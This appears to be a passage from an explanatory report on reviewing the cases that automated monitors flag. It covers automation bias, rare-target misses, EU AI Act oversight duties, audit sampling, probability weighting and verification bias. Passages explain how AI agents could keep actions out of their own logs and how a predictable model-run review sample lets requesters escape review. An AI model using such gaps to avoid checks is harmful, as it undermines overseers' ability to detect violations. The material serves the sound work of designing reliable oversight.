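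A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures made a meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues worry that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favourably, may overlook errors when they evaluate its output themselves.

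The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, and suspicion was an advantage in the experiment because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. If one figure in fifty had been wrong, most of the corrections would probably have been mistakes. Participants already held their attitudes before the experiment, so another trait that sceptics share could explain their results. The Greek teachers' behaviour does not contradict this finding, because Goulas and colleagues compared the effects of two labels, while Beck and colleagues compared people with different attitudes.

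### Rejecting a machine that is right

Kazim and Tomlinson describe three studies by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in the Netherlands, with 2,854 participants in total. Participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts, using a written evaluation and a numerical prediction of each teacher's performance. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when they believed an algorithm had made it than when they believed a person had.

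The participants in the third study were civil servants, and they were less likely to follow the algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this was because of a recent, widely reported scandal over childcare benefits, in which the Dutch tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality, among other things, to flag applicants for scrutiny.

People can also be selective about when they follow a machine. In the second study, participants relied more on a low prediction when the teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name. A reviewer who upholds flags against one group and dismisses similar flags against another may still have an ordinary override rate. Counting overrides can therefore identify a reviewer who never disagrees with the machine, but it cannot show whether the disagreements are fair.

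Seeing a machine make mistakes also reduces trust. In an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, participants initially trusted an automated aid, but after seeing it err they distrusted even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted. In the worked example, about five in six of the monitor's flags are false alarms, so reviewers would have many reasons to lose confidence in it. If they started dismissing flags by habit, recognition would fall.

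Professional radiologists also make too little use of AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as independent of their own information. Two readings that rely on the same clues tend to be right or wrong together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

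This doesn't conflict with the mammogram study, in which radiologists relied on the AI too much. That study showed what happens when a prediction is wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues report an average over all cases, and the same person could follow too many wrong predictions and too few right ones.

### Missing what is rare

Reviewers can also miss a violation without any influence from the machine. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original result, from experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets instead of 7%.

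Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for road hazards, weapons in baggage, and cancers in mammograms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer. People may miss even more when targets are very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

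Breast cancer screening is a search for a rare target, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which had cancer. Specialists missed a much higher share of the cancers when the cases were mixed into the normal workload.

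Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list three ways the rarity of targets could cause misses. People may give up searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, or attend less to the features that targets have. Some misses are just hasty responses, which people can catch if they are able to correct their last answer.

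Boredom may be a large part of why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times each, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, and mind wandering was the main explanation in most of the analyses. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect. They also measured mind wandering but did not manipulate it, so their evidence that it causes the misses is indirect.

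The effect has proved hard to remove. Becker and colleagues review attempts that failed, including making people wait before answering, filming them and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. Planting known targets worked better. In their first experiment, 102 students did two rounds of 250 searches in which a tenth of the displays had a target. One round, sometimes the first and sometimes the second, also included 50 extra searches with feedback. The students found more of the real targets in that round, and false alarms remained rare.

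The fictitious weapons used in airport security might therefore improve screeners' performance as well as measure it. But the benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. In a later experiment, detection improved less for targets that were rarely planted. If a company planted only familiar kinds of violation in its review queue, its reviewers might get no better at spotting new kinds.

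In oversight, the relevant prevalence is the share of violations among the cases a reviewer sees, which is the queue's precision. This favours machine flagging, because the monitor in the worked example raised that share from 0.1% to 16%, while the person's picks raised it to 4%. If rarity cut reviewers' recognition of violations among the monitor's flags from 0.9 to 0.7, about as large a fall as in Wolfe's experiments, they would still catch 56 harmful actions, compared with 18 among the person's picks at a recognition rate of 0.9.

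A person who approves every action sees a violation once in a thousand cases, so the effect should be stronger for them, even without the approval fatigue reported among users of coding agents. Reviewers who check random samples have the same problem. Even in a queue with good precision, some kinds of violation can almost never appear, and reviewers could miss these as easily as players missed the rarest items in the game. However, all these experiments used images, and people may behave differently when reading transcripts.

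### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act explicitly calls automation bias.

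The article's rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

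Awareness alone may not change much. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou argues that people need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to go wrong, and says her team is developing training to help teachers do this. None of the experiments above tested whether warning people about automation bias reduces it.

The EDPS's 2025 critique shows how oversight can fail even when a reviewer has the formal power to intervene, though it offers no legal interpretation of Article 14. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients,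 but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

EDPS also disputes the assumption that explanations make reviewers better at catching errors. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants using a machine's recommendations. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, freedom to disagree, and intentions that fit the role. A developer can build the first two into a system, as Article 14 requires, but the other two depend heavily on the employer. In a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants were no more likely to follow a fair AI's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they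 tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as the decision-maker when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

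## Drawing the sample: judgment, risk scores and chance

Inspectors following a hunch and monitors flagging cases both select the cases that look worst. If reviewers confirm violations in 16% of those cases, they still don't know how common violations are among the cases they never opened. Financial auditors have the same problem when they check a few dozen invoices and then give an opinion on a company's whole accounts. Their profession has detailed rules about which selection methods support a conclusion about the unchecked invoices.

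### How auditors choose what to check

Many countries have adopted ISA 530, an international standard on audit sampling. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, publishes its version as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Both standards treat sampling as checking part of a population to learn about the whole, and both require that every item have a chance of selection.

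An auditor who picks items because they look risky is not sampling. The PCAOB expects auditors to use their judgment to choose some items and examine every one, such as an invoice so large that an error in it alone could distort the accounts. Auditors can also use judgment to draw a sample, but then they have to look for typical items rather than suspicious ones.

In *haphazard* selection, the auditor picks items without any system while trying to avoid bias. IAASA warns against habits such as passing over items that are hard to find or always taking the first entry on a page. An auditor can try to resist these habits but can't calculate how much they affected the sample.

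Choosing items with a random number generator keeps the auditor's habits out of the selection. In *simple random* selection, every item has the same chance of being chosen. Taking every fiftieth item from a random starting point works about as well, unless the list has a pattern that repeats at the same interval. In *stratified* selection, the auditor divides the items into groups, for example by value or by the age of a debt, and draws at random within each group. If the items within each group are similar, a smaller total sample gives the same precision as simple random selection.

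Auditors can also select invoices with probability proportional to their value. They treat every euro in the accounts as a separate unit, draw some euros at random and examine the invoices that contain them. A €10,000 invoice is then 100 times as likely to be selected as a €100 invoice.

| How the auditor selects | Chance of selection | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Picks risky or large items | Not applicable | How much error those items contain, and nothing about the rest |
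| Picks typical items by judgment, or haphazardly | Unknown | An estimate for the population, with no calculated margin of error |
| Simple random | Known and equal | An estimate with a calculated margin of error |
| Stratified random | Known, may differ between groups | The same for each group, and for the population once the auditor combines the groups |
| Proportional to money value | Known, higher for larger items | An estimate in money, with a calculated margin of error |

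Both standards accept judgmental and haphazard samples as evidence. PCAOB considers statistical and nonstatistical sampling equally able to provide enough evidence, but only statistical sampling lets the auditor quantify the risk that the sample is misleading. IAASA does not allow haphazard selection for statistical sampling. In August, IAASB (2026), the board behind the international standards, proposed revising three related standards but not the one on sampling, so these rules look stable.

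The auditor then projects the errors from the sample to the population. In PCAOB's example, an auditor checks every twentieth of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is a twentieth of the population, so the projected overstatement is $60,000. The auditor adds any errors from the items examined in full and compares the total with the largest error the auditor can tolerate in the account.

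Two of IAASA's rules would be useful well beyond accounting. An auditor may leave an error out of the projection only after extra work has made it highly certain that the error is unrepresentative. And if the auditor can't check a selected item, perhaps because its documents are lost, and has no suitable alternative check, the item counts as an error. Boston's restaurant inspectors, by contrast, faced no penalty for leaving most of the algorithms' suggestions unvisited.

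No selection method can find items that are missing from the list being sampled. The PCAOB points out that an auditor who samples recorded sales will never find unrecorded ones, and suggests sampling shipping documents instead. Similarly, a sample from an AI agent's own log can't reveal an action the agent kept out of it. The overseer would need a separate record, such as a network traffic log.

The standards also separate *sampling risk*, the chance that an unrepresentative sample leads the auditor to a wrong conclusion, from the risk that the auditor overlooks an error in a document they examine. A larger sample reduces only the first risk. The second depends on recognition (*v*) and remains even if the auditor checks every item.

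### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

A case's *inclusion probability* is its chance of being selected for review. An overseer can set this probability higher for risky cases and still estimate the total number of violations without bias, as long as every case's probability is known and above zero. In the estimate, each violation that reviewers find counts as 1 divided by its inclusion probability. A violation with a 1 in 18 chance of selection counts as 18, because on average the draw misses 17 such violations for each one it selects.

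This works because a violation with inclusion probability π adds 1/π to the estimate if it is sampled and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is π × 1/π = 1, so the estimate equals, on average, the true number of violations.

Suppose a monitor rates 100 of 1,000 agent sessions as risky. Thirty of these are violations, and so are 18 of the other 900, which makes 48 in total. Reviewers open 50 sessions from each group and recognise every violation they see. On average they find 15 among the risky sessions and one among the others. Anyone who took the 16 violations in 100 reviews at face value would estimate 160 in the population, more than three times too many. The weighted estimate is correct:

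(15 × 2) + (1 × 18) = 48.

The estimate is right on average but can be well off in a single draw. About 35% of the time, the 50 ordinary sessions contain no violation at all, and the estimate comes out near 30. If they contain two, it comes out near 66. The split of reviews between the groups affects both this error and the number of violations found:

| How reviewers spend 100 reviews | Violations found, on average | Typical error in the estimated total |
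|---|---|---|
| All on risky sessions | 30 | No estimate for the other 900 |
| 50 risky, 50 other | 16 | 18 |
| 27 risky, 73 other | 10 | 16 |
| Simple random draw from all 1,000 | 5 | 20 |

The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimate. The split in the third row has the smallest error. An overseer who mainly wants to stop violations should put more reviews into the risky group than one who mainly wants to count them. The even split is a reasonable compromise here, because it finds three times as many violations as simple random selection and gives a slightly more precise estimate.

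Weighting can't correct for violations that reviewers fail to recognise. If reviewers recognised 90% of the violations they checked, the average estimate would fall from 48 to about 43, and nothing in the sample would reveal the shortfall.

### How many reviews it takes to find one failure

Sometimes an overseer only needs to find out whether a problem exists. If a share *p* of cases fail, a randomly selected case passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent selections all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So

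chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The formula explains an example in the PCAOB's standard, in which an auditor can tolerate a failure rate of 5% and finds no failures in 60 items. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain at least one failure about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60 = 0.954), so the auditor can reasonably accept a clean sample as evidence of a lower rate. The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so 60 items are about as informative about a million invoices as about ten thousand.

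In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) apply the same calculation to AI companies. They worry that staff approve AI-written research and code without understanding it. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer the questions. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the problem is fixed.

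Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all such work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.992). Sixteen audits would fall just short, at 98.998%. If only 5% would fail, a company would need 90 audits to reach 99%.

The calculation assumes that auditors select at random and that the results are independent. Failures can be concentrated in a few teams without affecting the calculation, as long as the auditors draw from all the company's work. If they took all 17 pieces from two teams, they would learn little about the others. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, *p* would in effect be 12.5%, and 17 audits would find a failure about 90% of the time.

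Random selection requires many reviews when failures are rare. In the earlier worked example, where one action in 1,000 was harmful, an overseer would need about 4,600 random reviews for a 99% chance of seeing at least one harmful action. Bodkin and colleagues accept that auditors will need warning signs to find rarer failures early. They would give auditors wide discretion to choose work that is important or new, or that people seem to have barely reviewed. They would also reserve some audits for random or stratified selection so that the company can follow trends.

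Their proposal also deals with the temptation to drop a case. If auditors decide after some preparation that work they chose themselves doesn't need a full audit, they may file a short report explaining why. They may not do this with randomly selected work.

### Using a machine's predictions without trusting them

The weighted estimate would be unbiased even if the monitor in the example above were quite inaccurate, because the monitor's ratings only changed how likely each session was to be reviewed. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published a form of this weighting in 1943, and in 2017 Facebook began publishing software that combines it with a model's scores.

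*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows how an auditor could use an AI system in this way. The system reads a company's records and predicts how much each transaction is misstated. Nobody knows how accurate the predictions will be for a new company, so the auditor needs a conclusion that holds even if they are useless.

Shekhar and colleagues show that the ideal method would select each transaction with probability proportional to the amount of money misstated in it. After weighting, every selected transaction would then give the same estimate of the total misstatement, so the estimate would have no sampling error. Auditors don't know the misstated amounts in advance, but they can use the AI's predictions instead, selecting each transaction in proportion to its money value multiplied by the share predicted to be wrong.

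This is risky if the predictions are poor. A badly misstated transaction with a score near zero would almost never be drawn, and if it were, its enormous weight would dominate the estimate. Shekhar and colleagues therefore recommend selecting by score only when the auditor knows how far off the scores can be.

Otherwise the auditor selects by money value alone and uses the scores afterward to adjust the estimate, a technique called *control variates*. The auditor knows the average score of the transactions available to select, so they can tell when the selected ones happen to have higher scores. If high scores have tended to go with large errors, the estimate is then probably too high, and the method lowers it. If the scores have shown no relation to the errors, the method gradually stops adjusting for them. The auditor can stop as soon as the margin of error is small enough, and the chance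 of a wrong conclusion stays below the chosen limit throughout.

In simulations, selecting by money value needed fewer checks than simple random selection, and accurate risk scores reduced the number further. But the misstatements were artificial, so it is uncertain how many fewer checks a real company's accounts would need.

A model's confidence in its own answers can serve the same purpose. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a set of exam questions by its stated confidence. They then simulated checking some answers from each group to estimate the model's overall accuracy, which was 80.54%. Language models are often badly overconfident, but here confidence only determined the groups, and the estimates showed almost no bias.

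How they divided the checks among the groups mattered more. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points when each group received checks in proportion to its size, and 4.56 points when every group received the same number. Most answers fell into a few confidence levels, so an equal split used many checks on groups that hardly affected the total.

Pinterest uses this kind of sampling every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run for more than a year. Each item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to the number of times users saw it that day multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant in the formula keeps the chance above zero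 for every item that anyone saw. New items without a score receive a typical one.

The risk score affects which items are selected, but a language model decides whether each one is a violation by reading it against the written policy. The system then divides each result by the item's chance of selection. Across three policy areas, the share of violations was 6 to 11 times as high in samples that used the risk score as in samples based on views alone.

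Dobi and colleagues also simulated what happens when the score deteriorates. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the margin of error grew by 63% in the worst case. Relying too heavily on the score widened the margin even more. When they raised the score to the fourth power, so that the sample consisted almost entirely of high-scoring items, the margin was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score.

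The language model's mistakes threaten the estimate more, because weighting doesn't remove them. If one view in 1,000 is of a violation and the model wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless views, about half of the violations it reports are false. Pinterest therefore has people check a random portion of the sample, selected by the same method, to measure how often the model is wrong. Pinterest corrects the published estimate only when false alarms make up too large a share of it, so smaller errors remain in the figures.

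These human checks can take up much of the labor that an automated judge saves. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, and asked whether measuring a judge's error rates would take fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers. It would in 6 of the 56 pairings on text questions and in none on questions with images. Pinterest's position is different because it labels more than 100,000 items a day, far more than people could, and accepts some error to get daily figures.

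### Who performs the draw

All these calculations depend on knowing each case's chance of selection. Companies increasingly have AI agents handle requests and records, and may just tell an agent to send a few at random to a person. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested whether models can follow such an instruction.

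They told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, "selected at random, independently of their content". The models saw one invented request at a time, each with a long random identifier like the ones databases assign. Out of 1,008 requests, a model following the policy would have selected about ten. GPT-6 Sol selected nine, GPT-6 Luna four, Claude Sonnet 5 two and Gemini 3.8 Flash none.

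GPT-6 Sol selected requests at almost exactly the right rate, but its choices were not random. Each identifier is a number written in an unusual notation, and the model seemed to select requests whose number fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. It selected five of the six such requests, and its other four choices all had identifiers with unusually low final digits. In a second batch of 1,008 requests, it selected 17 of the 18 with identifiers in the lowest 1% and no others.

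Anyone who knew the selection rule and could choose their requests' identifiers could keep all their requests out of review. That would make the estimate unreliable and remove the deterrent effect of an unpredictable check. An overseer who only counted reviews would not notice the problem.

The rule can also fail without anyone exploiting it. Some systems use identifiers that begin with the time of creation, so requests from the same day start with nearly the same digits. When Ezaki and colleagues used such identifiers, GPT-6 Sol sent 37 of 48 requests to review under a 1% policy and none under a 0.5% policy. When they added hyphens to the same identifiers, it sent none under the 1% policy either.

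Better instructions did not solve the problem. When the researchers told the models not to base their decisions on the identifier or any other part of the request, all four stopped selecting requests. They also selected none when the requests had no identifier. The models apparently had no internal source of randomness they could use to select requests so rarely, although the experiments show only their behavior, not how they reached their decisions.

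Supplying a random number worked much better. Each request now came with a number between 0 and 1, and the policy was to select requests with numbers below 0.01. All four models selected the six requests that qualified, and they followed the number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Six requests are a small test of rare selections, but in an earlier experiment, where half of the numbers meant the request should be reviewed, the models followed them in 383 of 384 answers.

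Ezaki and colleagues recommend generating a fresh random number for each decision in trusted code, where the people or systems sending requests can't see or influence it. Software could also make the whole selection without the model. They didn't test that option, but it seems preferable wherever ordinary software can access the list of cases, since comparing a number with 0.01 doesn't require a model. The same software can record each case's chance of selection, which reviewers need to weight their findings.

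## What the flagged cases cannot show about the rest

Suppose the company in the worked example has perfect reviewers. Its monitor flags 500 of the 100,000 actions, and the reviewers confirm 80 violations among them. Nobody has checked the other 99,500, so nobody knows of any violations there. An engineer calculating the monitor's sensitivity from these records would divide 80 flagged violations by 80 known violations and get 100%. The true figure is 80%, because the monitor missed another 20 violations.

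A much worse monitor would get the same score. If it had flagged only 8 of the 100 harmful actions, the reviewers would have confirmed those 8, known of no others and again calculated 100%. Reviewers can use the queue to calculate the monitor's precision, which is 16% here, but they cannot use it to estimate the miss rate, however carefully they read it.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with diagnostic tests. Doctors confirm prostate cancer with a biopsy, and they mostly recommend one to men whose blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is above a threshold. Researchers therefore find out who has cancer mainly among the men the test flagged. This causes an error in the test's measured accuracy called *verification bias*. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

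Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the correction with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and biopsies of 75 of them find cancer in 50. Another 40 patients have a biopsy despite a normal scan, and 5 of them have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan picked up 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

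But three in four patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with one in ten of the others. Begg and Greenes's method scales each group up to its full size:

cancers with an abnormal scan = 50 × (100 ÷ 75) ≈ 67

cancers with a normal scan = 5 × (400 ÷ 40) = 50

corrected sensitivity = 67 ÷ (67 + 50) ≈ 57%.

This correction also weights cases by their chance of selection, but nobody set those chances in advance. It assumes that patients with the same scan result were equally likely to have a biopsy whether or not they had cancer. If doctors chose the 40 because of worrying symptoms, cancer is probably rarer among the other 360, which would make 57% too low.

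Even estimating precision requires a similar assumption. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values, which include its precision, stay unbiased if only the test result determines who gets checked, but not if other information about the patient also affects that choice. Anthropic uses automated filters and AI-written summaries to narrow 2,000 flags down to one, so the share that reviewers confirm may differ from the monitor's precision.

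Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg examined 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that researchers had missed it in 26% of them.

One prostate cancer trial shows how much a test can miss. Among 2,950 men whose PSA had stayed at or below the usual threshold for seven years and whose physical examinations were normal, biopsies found cancer in 15%, according to NEJM Clinician. By contrast, *Screening for prostate cancer* cites a pooled sensitivity of 72.1% from studies that performed biopsies after abnormal results.

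These two figures are hard to reconcile. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 men are above the threshold and that all 100 have cancer. If 15% of the other 900 also have it, the test misses 135 cancers and its sensitivity is at most 43%. Part of the gap may come from which cancers count as worth finding, because biopsies also find small tumours that would never have caused harm.

### Checking cases that nobody flagged

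To learn the miss rate, someone has to look at unflagged cases. Suppose the company's reviewers open 5,000 of the 99,500 unflagged actions at random and find one violation. Each action in the sample stands for 19.9 unflagged actions, so they estimate that the monitor missed 19.9 violations:

estimated sensitivity = 80 ÷ (80 + 19.9) ≈ 80%.

That is almost exactly right, but only by luck. The 95% confidence interval for a count of one is very wide, and it puts the monitor's sensitivity anywhere from about 42% to 99%. The estimate would have changed a great deal if the reviewers had found one violation more or fewer:

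| Violations found in 5,000 random reviews | Estimated number missed | Estimated sensitivity | Chance of this result if the monitor missed 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 36% |
| 1 | 19.9 | 80% | 38% |
| 2 | 39.8 | 67% | 19% |
| 3 | 59.7 | 57% | 6% |

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medicine. In one study they describe, 435 women took their own swabs to be tested for signs of cervical cancer. Doctors gave 122 of them the definitive examination and found no disease in those whose swabs were negative. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have cut it to 70%. In Cronin and Vickers' simulations of 5,000 patients, a tenth of whom were checked, the corrected measure of accuracy was about as imprecise as one from 100 fully checked patients.

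Better detectors make this problem worse, because they leave fewer misses to count. The company's staff also have time for only 500 reviews, a tenth of what this check needs. Even if they stopped reviewing flags and used all 500 reviews on unflagged actions, they would find no violation about nine times out of ten.

Reviewers might also miss violations in the actions they open, because only about one in 5,000 unflagged actions is a violation. If they recognised only 27% of violations, as players did with the rarest items in the search game, they would find none in 5,000 reviews about three times out of four.

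Random samples on social media depend on reviewers in the same way. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured share of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rises from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected how people labelled the samples.

### What a clean sample allows

When reviewers find no violations in *n* random reviews, they can use the *rule of three* to estimate how common violations might still be. The upper 95% limit on the violation rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications and advised using it for more than 30 cases.

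The rule follows from the earlier formula for the chance that *n* random reviews all come back clean, (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the violation rate. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives as

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large *n* the answer is close to 3/*n*, or about 1% with 300 clean reviews.

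A 1% violation rate among the 99,500 unflagged actions would mean 995 missed violations, and the monitor that caught 80 would have a sensitivity of 7%. Even if reviewers checked 5,000 unflagged actions and found no violations, the monitor could still have missed up to about 60, and its sensitivity could be as low as 57%. An overseer who reports "no violations found" should therefore also give the number of reviews and the size of the unflagged population.

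### When a person chose the cases

People who choose cases by judgment leave the same gap. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied data in which human decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. A judge can find out whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing that person on bail. Researchers who want to test a risk score on past cases therefore have outcomes only for the defendants whom judges chose to release.

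D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the problem from work with a small-loans company. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers had approved an application that the AI would have rejected. But when the officers had rejected an application that the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check.

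The same thing happens when a company tests a new monitor against an engineer's past picks. Suppose each selects 500 actions, with 100 in common, and the engineer confirmed 30 of those 100 as violations. Nobody has reviewed the monitor's other 400 picks, so its precision could be anywhere from 30 ÷ 500 = 6% to 430 ÷ 500 = 86%. D'Amour discusses a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for calculating such ranges. Their width depends on how many cases the AI would accept that people did not. A randomised trial of two human processes can narrow the range, because each process reveals some outcomes that the other does not.

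Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between people in another way. Their method, *contraction*, starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. The model picks the riskiest of these for detention until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. The researchers then compare how many of the remaining defendants fail to appear with how many of those released by the stricter judge do. The comparison is fair only if strict and lenient judges receive similar defendants. The method also can't cover defendants whom even lenient judges detain.

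Human selection is harder to correct for than a monitor's because nobody knows each case's chance of being selected. An inspector may open a file after noticing smoke that no database records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decision-makers who see more than the recorded data. Without further assumptions, researchers can only put limits on how an algorithm compares with these decision-makers.

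*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual corrections for selection bias need every case to have some chance of entering the data. This condition fails when people never check certain cases because they find them easy to dismiss. Senegal's inspectors almost never audited firms with very low declared turnover, so their audits can't show how much those firms evade.

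A monitor with a fixed threshold also gives some cases no chance of review. But engineers can run it on old cases, list the ones it didn't flag, and sample from that list. They can't rerun an inspector's judgment this way, but an agency that relies on it could still draw some extra cases at random from everything the inspectors left out. This would measure what they miss without anyone having to explain their choices.

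### When past selections train the next selector

The gap can grow when an organisation uses its own findings to decide where to look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that sends police patrols to areas based on records of past crime. Officers discover crime only where they go, and their discoveries enter the records.

In the simplest version, one officer covers two areas, represented by red and black balls in an urn. Each day the software draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

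If both areas have the same crime rate, a sensible system would learn to send the officer to each half the time. In the model, the long-run split is instead random, with odds that depend on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, every split is equally likely. The officer finds crime in each area in proportion to the visits, so the records seem to confirm whatever split the early draws produced.

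When the rates differ, even if they are 10% and 11%, the model eventually sends the officer only to the area with more crime. But with rates that close, the number of recorded crimes would have to grow about a hundred-billion-fold for the less-visited area's balls to become ten times rarer relative to the other's. A real police force would therefore stay near the arbitrary early split for its whole existence.

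The concentration can appear much faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using past incident records and estimates of drug use, and gradually dropped old incidents from the data. The area with more drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol there.

Residents' crime reports don't depend on where officers go. Including them brought the split closer to the true one but did not remove the error, even under the favorable assumption that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

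The remedy is to discard some of what officers find. If the software sends them to one of two areas 90% of the time, it drops 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those in the other. With equal crime rates, each area then contributes the same number of records on average, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. On average, this gives the same result as weighting each discovery to account for its chance of selection. In the simulations, the corrected model settled around the true rates. The method still needs some patrols in every area and assumes officers are equally good at finding crime in each. Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail if discoveries and reports do not follow true crime rates.

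A similar loop can form when engineers retrain a monitor on reviewed flags. Suppose agents commit two kinds of violation equally often, but the monitor flags only one. Reviewers then confirm only that kind, so the new training examples include none of the other kind. If the engineers also label every unflagged action as harmless, they train the monitor to keep ignoring it. The loop may be weaker than in the urn, which uses only a count for each area, because a monitor that reads what an agent did might learn something from one kind of violation that helps it recognise the other.

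### What appeals can prove

Social media platforms remove far more posts than people can recheck, so they learn about many wrongful removals only when users appeal. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets users challenge such decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. That rate can't be applied to all decisions, since people with good grounds may be more likely to appeal.

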